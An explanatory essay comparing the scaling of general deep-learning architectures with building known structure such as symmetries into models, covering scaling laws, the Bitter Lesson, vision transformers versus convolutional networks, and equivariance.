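# Whether Scaling Deep Learning Is the Best Route to AI Capability Outside Language

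## What scaling means, and what would make another route better

In machine learning, scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data and the computation used to train it, while keeping the method much the same. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known products of this approach. Researchers have since applied it to molecules, cells, weather, tables of numbers and robots, where data are often scarcer than text and people often already know a good deal about the problem. Other routes in these fields include building known facts into the model and changing what it learns from. Comparing the routes requires a few terms and one formula, mostly from work on text.

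A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and large models have billions of them. Training changes the parameters a little at a time so that the network's outputs on a set of examples get closer to the right answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

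A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It works on tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list with information from other tokens, and a small network then transforms each list separately. Little of this is specific to language. A token can also be an atom or a patch of an image, so the transformer serves as a general-purpose architecture.

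Pretraining is the stage in which a model trains on a large general dataset, before developers adapt it to particular tasks. A text model learns to predict the next token. It gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The later adaptation often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives pretraining most of the credit for what models can do, and treats the later techniques mainly as ways to draw out abilities the model already has.

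### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in each resource when the others were plentiful, with an exponent of about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. These exponents are small, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

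Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that is still the usual reference:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on finite data. A and B set the scale of these penalties, and the scaling exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The loss above E is the reducible error.

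In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and found that the published curve did not fit them well, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it size and data penalties of about 0.08 each and a total loss of about 1.97, most of which is the floor, E.

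If only 5 billion tokens exist, the smallest amount in the original experiments, the data penalty rises to about 0.59, and a bigger model does not reduce it. The basic difficulty with scaling in a field where data are scarce is that a bigger model reduces only one of the formula's two penalties.

When data are not the limit, developers must decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Training a transformer takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (two to compute the output and four to work out the corrections), so compute C ≈ 6ND. Minimising L for a fixed C gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is about one half, and parameters and data should grow in step. Kaplan and colleagues had instead estimated that a tenfold increase in budget called for a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as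 much data. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the difference partly to a training schedule that Kaplan's group had not adjusted to the length of each run. Scaling laws are fitted to experiments that can mislead, and their leading practical advice changed within two years for the same kind of data and the same architecture.

### Constant factors and exponents

If an error term falls as 1/D^β, where D is the amount of data, halving it takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. That is 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much when β is 0.1, and 2^2, or 4, times as much when β is 0.5. A laboratory that can double its dataset every year would need ten years to halve the error in the first case and two in the second.

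One model can beat another by having a smaller multiplier (a lower A or B) with the same exponent, or by having a larger exponent. The table below shows how the reducible error of three imaginary models changes as data grow. The first, the plain model, has an exponent of 0.1. The second has the same exponent but starts with half the error. The third starts with the same error as the plain model but has an exponent of 0.2.

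| Data, relative to the start | Plain model | Constant-factor advantage | Exponent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A constant-factor advantage stays at two to one at every scale, while an exponent advantage keeps growing. The two rivals are tied in the middle row, so a comparison at a single scale cannot show which kind of advantage a model has. Finding out requires runs at several scales, across a range wide enough to distinguish the slopes.

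A constant advantage can also be large. When the exponent is 0.1, halving a model's error has the same effect as giving it about 1,000 times more data, at every scale. A field that gains a few thousand new measurements a year would never close that gap by collecting more. Either a general-purpose or a specialised model can have the better exponent. A general-purpose model that starts out worse but improves faster will overtake a specialised one if there is enough data to reach the crossing point.

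In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) measured scaling exponents for models of atoms and found that they differ by architecture. They therefore dispute, for these models, the common view that the choice among capable architectures changes only the constant factor, which they connect with Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". That view has some support from work on text, where Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40, at a fixed number of parameters, and the loss barely changed. However, that experiment compared only transformers.

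### Inductive bias and equivariance

The architectures in such comparisons usually differ in their inductive bias, meaning any assumption that favors some solutions over others before the learner has seen the data. A learner needs some inductive bias because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many rules. The dispute is over how much of it a designer should supply.

Symmetry is the cleanest case. Take a molecule, described by the type and position of each atom, and a model that predicts its energy and the force on each atom. Rotate the molecule. Its energy stays the same, and the forces rotate along with it. A model whose architecture guarantees this behaviour is equivariant. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, state the condition as f(g·x) = g·f(x), where x is the input, f is the network and g is a transformation such as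 a rotation: transforming the input and then applying the network gives the same result as applying the network and then transforming the output. (The energy is the special case in which the output does not change at all.)

An unconstrained model has no such guarantee. It receives the rotated molecule as a different list of coordinates and has to learn from examples that both lists describe the same molecule. Data augmentation helps by adding rotated copies of the training molecules. The argument for equivariance is that training narrows down a space of possible functions, and an equivariant model starts from a much smaller space that still contains the right one. But a large model with plenty of data may learn the symmetry anyway, and equivariant operations are often slower and more complicated to run.

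A standard transformer also has inductive biases. Attention ignores the order of its tokens, so unless designers add information about position, shuffling the inputs only shuffles the outputs. This would be a serious defect for sentences, but it suits a set of atoms, because the numbering of atoms has no physical meaning. Brehmer and colleagues make this point about their own baseline, a transformer that predicts how rigid objects move and collide. They left out the position information, restricted half of the attention to parts of the same object, and forced each object to move as a rigid whole, which improved the predictions substantially. They did this for both the baseline and the equivariant model. Nearly all comparisons of "general" and "structured" models are likewise between models with less structure and models with more.

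### Three claims about scaling

The claim that scaling works can mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

One claim is that error falls predictably as resources grow. In language, the evidence for this is strong within limits. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann's formula on Hoffmann's own data and found that it fits the full dataset well. But when the formula is fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens.

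A different claim is that scaling a general-purpose architecture gives the lowest error for a given amount of data or compute. Predictability does not establish this, because a worse model can follow a power law as closely as a better one. Both transformers followed power laws in the rigid-body experiments, but the equivariant one had the lower error at every compute budget tested. The comparison also depends on whether the models are matched on data or compute. When Brehmer and colleagues held compute fixed and varied the number of distinct training examples, data augmentation largely closed the gap between the two models. How compute is measured matters too, because two of their models with the same count of operations could differ as much as tenfold in training time.

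Another claim is that lower training error brings useful ability. Chinchilla is good evidence for this. Its predecessor, Gopher, had four times as many parameters, less than a quarter of the data and about the same training compute. The corrected formula estimates a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. OpenAI's models provide similar evidence over a longer period. According to Pachocki, fluent conversation arrived with GPT-3.5, productive step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4, and groundbreaking results in mathematics with a recent model whose loss was lower still. He adds that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

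Ability can also rise while pretraining loss stays the same. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. According to his figures for OpenAI's models, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. So even in language, a model can have a lower pretraining loss than another and still be less capable. There is even less reason to assume that lower loss means greater ability in fields where the training task is further from the work the model is meant to do.

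### What made text favourable

Text had an unusual combination of advantages, most obviously its quantity. Kaplan and colleagues called language a "natural domain" for studying AI partly because the world's text offers so much to learn from. Hoffmann's group could train every model in their study on less than one pass through the available data, so the error in training was a fair estimate of the error on new text. When a dataset is small, a model that sees the same examples many times can memorise them, and its training error is then a poor guide to its error on new cases. The 34 million molecules that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used contain about 920 million atoms, which is roughly 1/1,500 of Chinchilla's training data if each atom counts as a token. Each molecule also needed a computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculation to supply the right answer.

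The training task for language models was also close to their eventual use. People can state most reasoning problems and their answers in words, so training a model to predict text well trains it for something like the job. Training a model to fill in missing measurements from a cell teaches it a narrower skill, and whether that skill helps it predict what a drug will do to the cell has to be tested by experiment.

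What a model learned from one kind of text carried over to others. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and also tested them on books and Wikipedia. The loss on those texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in line with the loss on web pages, so one large training run improved predictions on many kinds of text at once. That spreads the cost over many uses, which is much of the reason a very large run is worth paying for.

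Text has the disadvantage of a high floor E, and OpenAI concedes that nobody knows exactly where that floor lies. Brehmer and colleagues note that in a deterministic physics problem there is no clear reason to expect a floor of any practical size. A model with a good exponent could therefore keep reducing its error for much longer on such a problem than on text.

These conditions determine how far forecasters can apply the record of language models to other fields. Part of that record does not come from scaling in the strict sense. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Better methods for pretraining on text may not help a model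 of proteins. Progress is uneven even among tasks that language models already do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures of capability but not on a fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such tasks. A forecast for robots or cell biology needs that field's own scaling exponent, an estimate of how much more data anyone can get, and some evidence that lower error there leads to useful results.

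## The case for general architectures and more data

The usual starting point for this position is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over seven decades of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a wide margin. He meant search, in which a program tries many possibilities, and learning.

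He gives four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding an understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns which positions tend to win. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, early programs searched for edges and simple shapes, and neural networks that learn from images replaced them.

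Sutton's argument rests on the falling price of computation. The amount available during a typical research project is roughly fixed, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve results, and it does help at first. But far more computation soon becomes available, and by then, Sutton argues, the knowledge-based system has levelled off. Its special-purpose parts make the extra computation harder to exploit, and the world is too complicated to describe fully by hand. The breakthrough comes from a rival approach based on search or learning. Sutton therefore wants researchers to build in methods of discovery rather than what people have already discovered.

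Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a weak reading of Sutton's essay, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge, from a strong reading, that scale is all anyone needs. Sutton's text supports only the weak reading. He never writes that computation is enough, and he mentions that someone also had to find a way to use it well.

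Even the weak reading generalises from four cases that Sutton chose for their prominence, and he does not look for cases in which built-in knowledge lasted. In his vision example, he credits the success of modern systems to networks that use only "convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but convolution is itself a built-in symmetry, and he later lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in.

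### Training data in disguise

Sutton describes the plateau but does not derive it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, comes closer to explaining it. *Bias is the Absence of Data* (Yan, 2025) quotes him as saying that most methods, but not all, add nothing over a plain baseline at scale because they are "extra training data in disguise".

The argument is that assumptions built into an architecture and training examples can rule out the same wrong answers. A network can be designed to recognize a cat wherever it appears in an image, or it can learn to do so from many pictures of cats in different places. Once it has seen enough pictures, the built-in assumption adds nothing new.

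The data penalty in the scaling law is B/D^β, where D is the number of training examples. If an assumption built into the architecture is worth K extra examples, the penalty becomes B/(D + K)^β. The new penalty divided by the old one is (1 + K/D)^(−β), which approaches 1 as D grows, so the assumption reduces the penalty by a smaller fraction. If K is 10 million and β is 0.5, the assumption cuts the penalty by 70% with 1 million real examples, 29% with 10 million, 5% with 100 million and 0.5% with a billion.

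This conclusion depends on K staying fixed. If an assumption instead makes every real example count as four, it halves the penalty at every scale when β = 0.5. This is a constant-factor advantage, which never fades in relative terms. An assumption that raises β gives an exponent advantage, which grows. So the "data in disguise" argument predicts a fading advantage only for structure that is worth a limited number of examples, and only measurement can show whether a particular structure is like that.

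A wrong assumption built into an architecture rules out the right answer, which adds an error that no amount of data removes. A network that could only compare neighbouring pixels, for example, would keep making mistakes about objects whose parts lie far apart. This is probably the best explanation for the plateau Sutton describes, and it is a reason to prefer weaker assumptions once data are plentiful.

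*The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) includes a small test of whether the benefit of an inductive bias fades with more training data, using language models that write low-level programs called kernels. Adding an inductive bias raised one Qwen model's correctness score from 0.02 to 0.12, but raised the score of a related model with additional pretraining on code only from 0.22 to 0.23. The smaller gain fits the prediction, though a handful of models is too few to establish the shape of the decline.

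### Practical advantages of a shared recipe

A general architecture can be the better choice even when it is no more accurate. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies a language-style transformer to images with as few changes as possible. This let the researchers use existing language-model software almost unchanged. Earlier attention patterns designed for images looked efficient in theory but took complex engineering to run well on AI chips. *On the Interplay between Scale and Inductive Bias in Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis from ETH Zurich, also attributes the transformer's spread to its fit with hardware, since processing a sequence in parallel let researchers train larger networks on more data.

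A shared architecture also makes it easier to combine different kinds of data, since one model can process both image patches and words as tokens. Smith, Brock and colleagues concede this advantage in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), even though their paper defends the older, more specialised convolutional networks.

Companies also have a financial reason to favor scaling. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk investment: they know that buying more data and compute will get them something, while research may yield nothing. But he also said that pretraining data are finite, and he expected a return to an "age of research", this time with big computers.

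Outside language, the returns from scaling can be harder to predict. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a study of models trained on satellite imagery, found that pretraining loss poorly predicted performance on real tasks. Choosing models by their loss took roughly two to five times as much compute to reach the same task score, so scaling laws in that field have to be fitted to task performance. An earlier study of ordinary photographs, *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021), analysed more than 4,800 experiments on image models with 10 million to 10 billion parameters. It found that performance on later tasks levelled off as pretraining accuracy rose.

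### Image recognition as a test

Image recognition is the main test of the argument outside language, because researchers have trained both structured and general architectures on datasets ranging from a million images to several billion.

A convolutional network has assumptions about images built into its architecture. It slides a small grid of adjustable numbers, called a filter, across the image and computes a score at each position. Each score depends only on nearby pixels, an assumption called locality. The network uses the same filter everywhere, so shifting the image shifts the scores by the same amount, a property called translation equivariance. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won a contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and convolutional networks then dominated computer vision for almost a decade.

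The vision transformer drops most of this structure. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and treats each patch as a token. At that patch size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. Any patch can attend to any other from the first layer on. The model starts with no information about which patches are neighbours and learns this from the images. After training, the numbers that encoded position were similar for nearby patches and reflected the grid's rows and columns.

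The 2020 results from Dosovitskiy and colleagues remain the standard illustration of the bitter lesson. When trained on ImageNet alone (1.3 million images), their transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, of similar size, and larger transformers did worse than smaller ones. With 14 million images, the larger transformers caught up. The full benefit of size appeared only with JFT, Google's in-house collection, which then held 303 million labelled images. After pretraining on JFT and further training on ImageNet, the largest transformer classified 88.55% of ImageNet's test images correctly. A large ResNet pretrained on the same data scored 87.54% and used about four times as much compute.

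A cleaner comparison used random subsets of JFT and the same training settings for each. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more. Hybrids, which put convolutional layers in front of a transformer, had a slight edge at small compute budgets that disappeared at large ones, much as one would expect if the assumption built into convolution were worth a fixed number of examples. The paper's conclusion was that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

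Other researchers removed still more structure. MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, both from 2021, replaced attention with plain layers of multiplications and additions that mix information between patches. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) credits them with beating standard transformers on larger datasets, but only in a one-line summary of other people's work, and vision researchers did not go on to adopt such networks. The ETH thesis tested the multilayer perceptron, which has almost no structure, and found that scale produced surprisingly good performance, though this does not show that it can match the best architectures.

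### Convolutional networks catch up

The 2020 comparison used old ResNets, which weakened it. According to figures in *CoAtNet* (2021), a newer convolutional network, NFNet-F4+, reached 89.2% after pretraining on JFT's 300 million images, with about three quarters of the compute that the largest transformer used to reach 88.55%. CoAtNet itself, a hybrid of convolution and attention, reached 89.77% with training resources similar to NFNet's. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network that matched or outperformed Swin transformers of similar size after pretraining on a large dataset.

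In the largest of these comparisons, Smith and colleagues pretrained NFNets on a version of JFT with about 4 billion images. The loss followed a power law in compute, as it does for language models. They compared their results with published ones for transformers that other groups had pretrained on about 3 billion images, and estimated how long pretraining those transformers would have taken on the same chips.

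| Model | Type | Pretraining compute (thousand TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

Changing the final training on ImageNet raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the datasets differ and the NFNets were tuned for this type of chip and run less well on others. Still, differences of a tenth of a point are small compared with the effect of data. The best NFNet without extra pretraining data had scored 86.8%, so large-scale pretraining cut errors by more than a quarter.

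Smith and colleagues conclude that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data mattered most for any sensibly designed model. That is a fair reading, but the results support only part of Sutton's argument. The advantage of built-in structure faded, consistent with Sutskever's remark, but the structured networks did not level off or hold back progress, even at 4 billion images. The vision results indicate that in a field with that much data, the choice between these architectures hardly affects accuracy, so the decision rests on the practical arguments.

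### Where vision stands in 2026

The practical arguments have mostly favoured transformers. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters, trained without human labels on 1.689 billion images. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), the images came from a curated set of public Instagram posts. *RADIO1D* (2026) treats the model as a leading one for tasks that need an answer for every part of an image, such as outlining objects. Models that combine images and text usually use another transformer, SigLIP 2. Designers are still refining vision transformers, and *ViT-5* (2026) improves individual components but keeps the overall design.

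Convolutional networks are still used, often as smaller models that learn from a large transformer. The DINOv3 team trained small transformers and ConvNeXts to imitate its 7-billion-parameter model. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) tested models on detecting changes between satellite images. The large ConvNeXt scored 0.8515 for overlap with the correct answer, against 0.8330 for a transformer with about four times as many parameters. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) describes convolutional networks as a strong and widely used baseline in factories, where small defects and repetitive textures suit their assumption that nearby pixels are related.

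Some apparent differences between the architectures have other causes. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) revisited a gap on microscope images of cells that earlier work had attributed to the convolutional design. It found that pretraining explained most of the gap. When both kinds of network started from random parameters, they scored 88% and 87.8%.

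In the newest results, a single model handles several vision tasks. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) took Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro and lightly trained it to give its answers as pictures, for instance by painting every car in a street scene one colour. On Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes, it scored 69.9 for labelling regions, against 65.2 for the specialist SAM 3. It also narrowly beat a specialist at judging distance. None of these models had trained on the benchmarks' own images. A specialist that had done so scored 84.2 on Cityscapes, so a general model still loses by a wide margin where someone has collected data for the exact task.

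Models that handle both text and images offer another test of general architectures. Most of them pass each image through a separately pretrained visual encoder such as SigLIP 2. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares models of up to 44 billion parameters trained with and without one. The two designs performed almost identically on text. The models without an encoder did worse on material with images at every compute budget tested, and at the largest budget they needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. But they improved faster as compute increased, and the fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train a recent flagship model.

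That crossing is an extrapolation, and it assumes an encoder of fixed size. It comes early for science and mathematics problems, where the images are mostly text and simple diagrams, and much later for describing photographs or reading text in images. The encoder's value comes from the images it was trained on, so using one is an indirect way of adding data.

### Human knowledge in the data

Rogers objects that this account overlooks the human knowledge in training data. Sutton wrote about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, but a language model also depends on the knowledge of everyone who wrote its training text, and Rogers thinks scaling has increased that dependence. Developers now choose training data by testing which mixtures raise scores on selected benchmarks. She compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, with hundreds of examples now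 replacing each rule. Sutton himself said in 2025 that language models are partly a way of putting in lots of human knowledge.

Human knowledge enters deep learning through the training data. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars that developers spend on doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers. He likens this to a revival of expert systems, the hand-programmed AI of an earlier era. In vision, people or their software sorted JFT's images into about 30,000 classes, and people curated the Instagram pictures used to train DINOv3. Data augmentation also relies on human knowledge because, as *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out, a person has to know which alterations leave the right answer unchanged.

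The objection refutes the claim that scaling needs no human knowledge. It is a weaker argument against general architectures, because they can absorb whatever knowledge the data contain. But a field that moves its knowledge out of the architecture has to find that knowledge again in its data, which can be harder than it was for text and photographs, because billions of people had already made those for other reasons. Rogers limits her claim to subjects in which human knowledge is a large part of what the model must learn, which excludes physics and abstract logic. In those subjects, examples can come from measurement or calculation, and the difficulty is getting enough of them.

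### Fields without plentiful data

All of Sutton's examples had enough data. The rules of chess and Go are a perfect simulator, so a program can generate as many games as computing time allows, and Rogers adds that it can also choose which situations to learn from. Speech and vision had huge collections of recordings and photographs. Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper, but it gives no reason to expect laboratory measurements to get cheaper too. In the 2020 experiments, 9 million labelled images were too few for the transformer to perform best, and many scientific datasets are much smaller than that.

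Data is also scarce in optical flow, the vision task of working out how every pixel moves between two frames of a video. Correct answers for real videos are extremely hard to obtain, so researchers train on artificial videos, including a dataset made from warped pictures of chairs. Yan reports that, as of August 2025, specialised designs still beat the simpler transformers that several groups had tried. These designs typically have a built-in step that compares every patch of one frame with every patch of the other, and they refine their estimate repeatedly.

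Defenders of scaling can reply that a field with little data can draw on a field that has more, or use examples generated by another model, as the protein model SimpleFold does. Optical flow gives this reply some support. A recent method called WAFT uses large vision modules that other groups pretrained on plentiful images, and it performs very well without the patch-comparison step. However, it still needs repeated refinement. A version that used the same computation for a single direct prediction had nearly twice the error.

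## The case for building known structure into the model

In many scientific fields, correct examples are hard to obtain, but people already know something about the answer. Chemists, for example, know without collecting data that rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged. Supporters of built-in structure argue that a model should not use scarce examples to relearn such facts, and that a model trained on examples alone may never learn them exactly. They often begin with a theorem about learning in general, but it proves less than people tend to assume.

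### The no-free-lunch theorem

There are only 16 black-and-white images that are two pixels wide and two pixels high. A rule that sorts them into two classes can give each image either label, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules. If a learner knows the labels of 13 images, eight rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other three. Each of those three images has one label under four of the rules and the other label under the remaining four. Whatever the learner predicts, it therefore gets half of them wrong when averaged over the eight rules, which is no better than guessing at random.

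David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) state it for problems with two classes in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. If every way of labelling the world is equally likely, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on examples outside its training set. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure that turns data into predictions. The theorem counts only new examples because a learner's ability to reproduce its training set is usually of no interest and could mislead, as Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*

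Wolpert's result assumes that all labellings are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that he never justified this assumption, and that it amounts to assuming learning is impossible, since past examples then carry no information about new ones. Without the assumption, a weaker claim still holds, that any procedure using data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. Every successful learner therefore has an inductive bias, but it does not follow that molecules and photographs need different ones.

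In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations could do well on real problems in many fields. They measure the complexity of a dataset by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Real datasets compress well, unlike almost all randomly labelled ones. The team rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to convolutional networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned the correct labels more readily than random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. Language models also favoured simple sequences, even before training.

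So the theorem is weak support for specialised architectures. Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer supporters of these architectures a better starting point. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules, and theory can justify a method relative to the candidates it is given. The practical question is how much less data a method needs when it is given good candidates.

### How a symmetry shrinks the search

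Suppose that rotating one of the tiny images by a quarter turn never changes its class. The 16 images then fall into six groups: all white, one black pixel, two black pixels side by side, two on a diagonal, three black pixels, and all black. Images in the same group must have the same label, so only 2^6 = 64 of the 65,536 rules remain. A learner can identify the right rule from six labelled examples, one from each group, instead of the 16 it would need without the symmetry.

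The reduction is less than fourfold because some images look the same after a turn. Such images become rarer as the number of pixels grows. The 512 images of three by three pixels form 140 groups, and the 65,536 images of four by four pixels form 16,456, a ratio of 3.98. For photographs, the ratio is practically four.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved how such a reduction affects learning. In their setting, the error on new examples falls in proportion to

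(V/n)^(s/(s + d/2))

where n is the number of examples, s is the smoothness of the function to be learned, and V and d are the volume and dimension of the space of inputs after equivalent inputs have been merged. Four rotations divide V by four, which has the same effect as multiplying n by four. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) adds that, in a similar setting, the gain approaches the number of transformations only as the dataset grows.

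A fourfold saving is only a constant-factor advantage. A continuous symmetry can do better because it also lowers d, which raises the exponent. Rotational symmetry in space can remove three dimensions. Three atoms have nine coordinates, so d falls from nine to six, and with s = 6 the exponent rises from 0.57 to 0.67. For 20 atoms, d falls only from 60 to 57. If s grows in proportion, to 40, the exponent rises from 0.57 to just 0.58. By this formula, rotational symmetry should noticeably improve the exponent only for small systems.

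The proof covers kernel regression, an older method that makes predictions based on how similar a new case is to the training examples. Neural networks behave like kernel regression only under certain conditions, so the exponents that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured for networks are better evidence about real models of atoms.

### Geometric deep learning

*Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) turned the use of symmetry into a general method for designing networks. It starts from the curse of dimensionality. If a learner knows only that the answer changes smoothly with the inputs, the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Covering each input in steps of one tenth of its range takes about 1,000 examples for three inputs, but about 10^30 for the 30 coordinates of a ten-atom molecule, which is more than any laboratory could collect.

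Physical data have two properties that can make learning easier when built into a model, symmetry and scale separation. Scale separation means that much of the important information remains in a coarser version of the data, such as a photograph at lower resolution.

The method borrows from the mathematician Felix Klein, who in 1872 proposed classifying geometries by the transformations that leave their properties unchanged. Bronstein and colleagues apply a similar idea to neural networks. A designer lists the transformations that should not matter and builds layers that are equivariant to them. A chain of equivariant layers is also equivariant, and a final averaging step can make the output unaffected by the transformations. For shifts of an image, this method produces the convolutional network. For data with no natural order, it produces networks for sets and graphs, and Bronstein and colleagues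 include transformers in this family.

*Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (Manolache and Niepert, 2026) illustrates how much flexibility an equivariant layer gives up. The layer in its example handles 13 numbers: two plain numbers, two arrows in space with three components each, and one more complicated quantity with five components. An ordinary layer that turns 13 numbers into 13 others has 169 adjustable weights. The equivariant layer has nine. It cannot mix arrows with plain numbers, and it must treat all three components of an arrow alike, because otherwise a rotation would change the result in the wrong way.

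The designer still has to choose a symmetry that holds for the task. Flipping a tissue sample under the microscope doesn't change the diagnosis, so a model that classifies tissue slides can ignore reflections. A model that classifies road signs has to take them into account, because a sign's mirror image can have a different meaning.

### Four places to put the same knowledge

Besides the architecture, developers can put a known fact in the training data, the loss, or a simulator or equation that works alongside the network.

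| Where the knowledge goes | Main cost | Guarantee | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Special layers, often slower and harder to train | Exact, apart from rounding | More data cannot correct it |
| Augmented data | More training | None | Misleading examples, which developers can remove |
| Penalty in the loss | Extra computation and a weight to tune | None | Real data can partly override it |
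| Simulator or known equation | Running it, often during training as well | Only for the parts that the network cannot alter | A learned correction may repair some of the error |

Building a symmetry into a network's architecture gives the strongest guarantee that the network will respect it. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) measured how far trained networks departed from symmetry under rotations and shifts. Networks with the symmetry built in had an error of about one to three millionths under three training algorithms, while an ordinary network had an error of 0.665. Building in a symmetry is harmful when the task doesn't have it. A network built to ignore reflections must give "turn left" and "turn right" arrows the same label, no matter how many road signs it trains on.

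Data augmentation works with any architecture, but the network may learn the symmetry imperfectly. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) derived a way to measure what percentage of a model's loss comes from imperfectly learned symmetry. Developers can use it to judge whether an exact constraint would improve the model much further. A mistaken augmentation also does damage. For example, flipped road signs would carry the wrong labels. But the developer can delete the flipped copies and retrain the same network.

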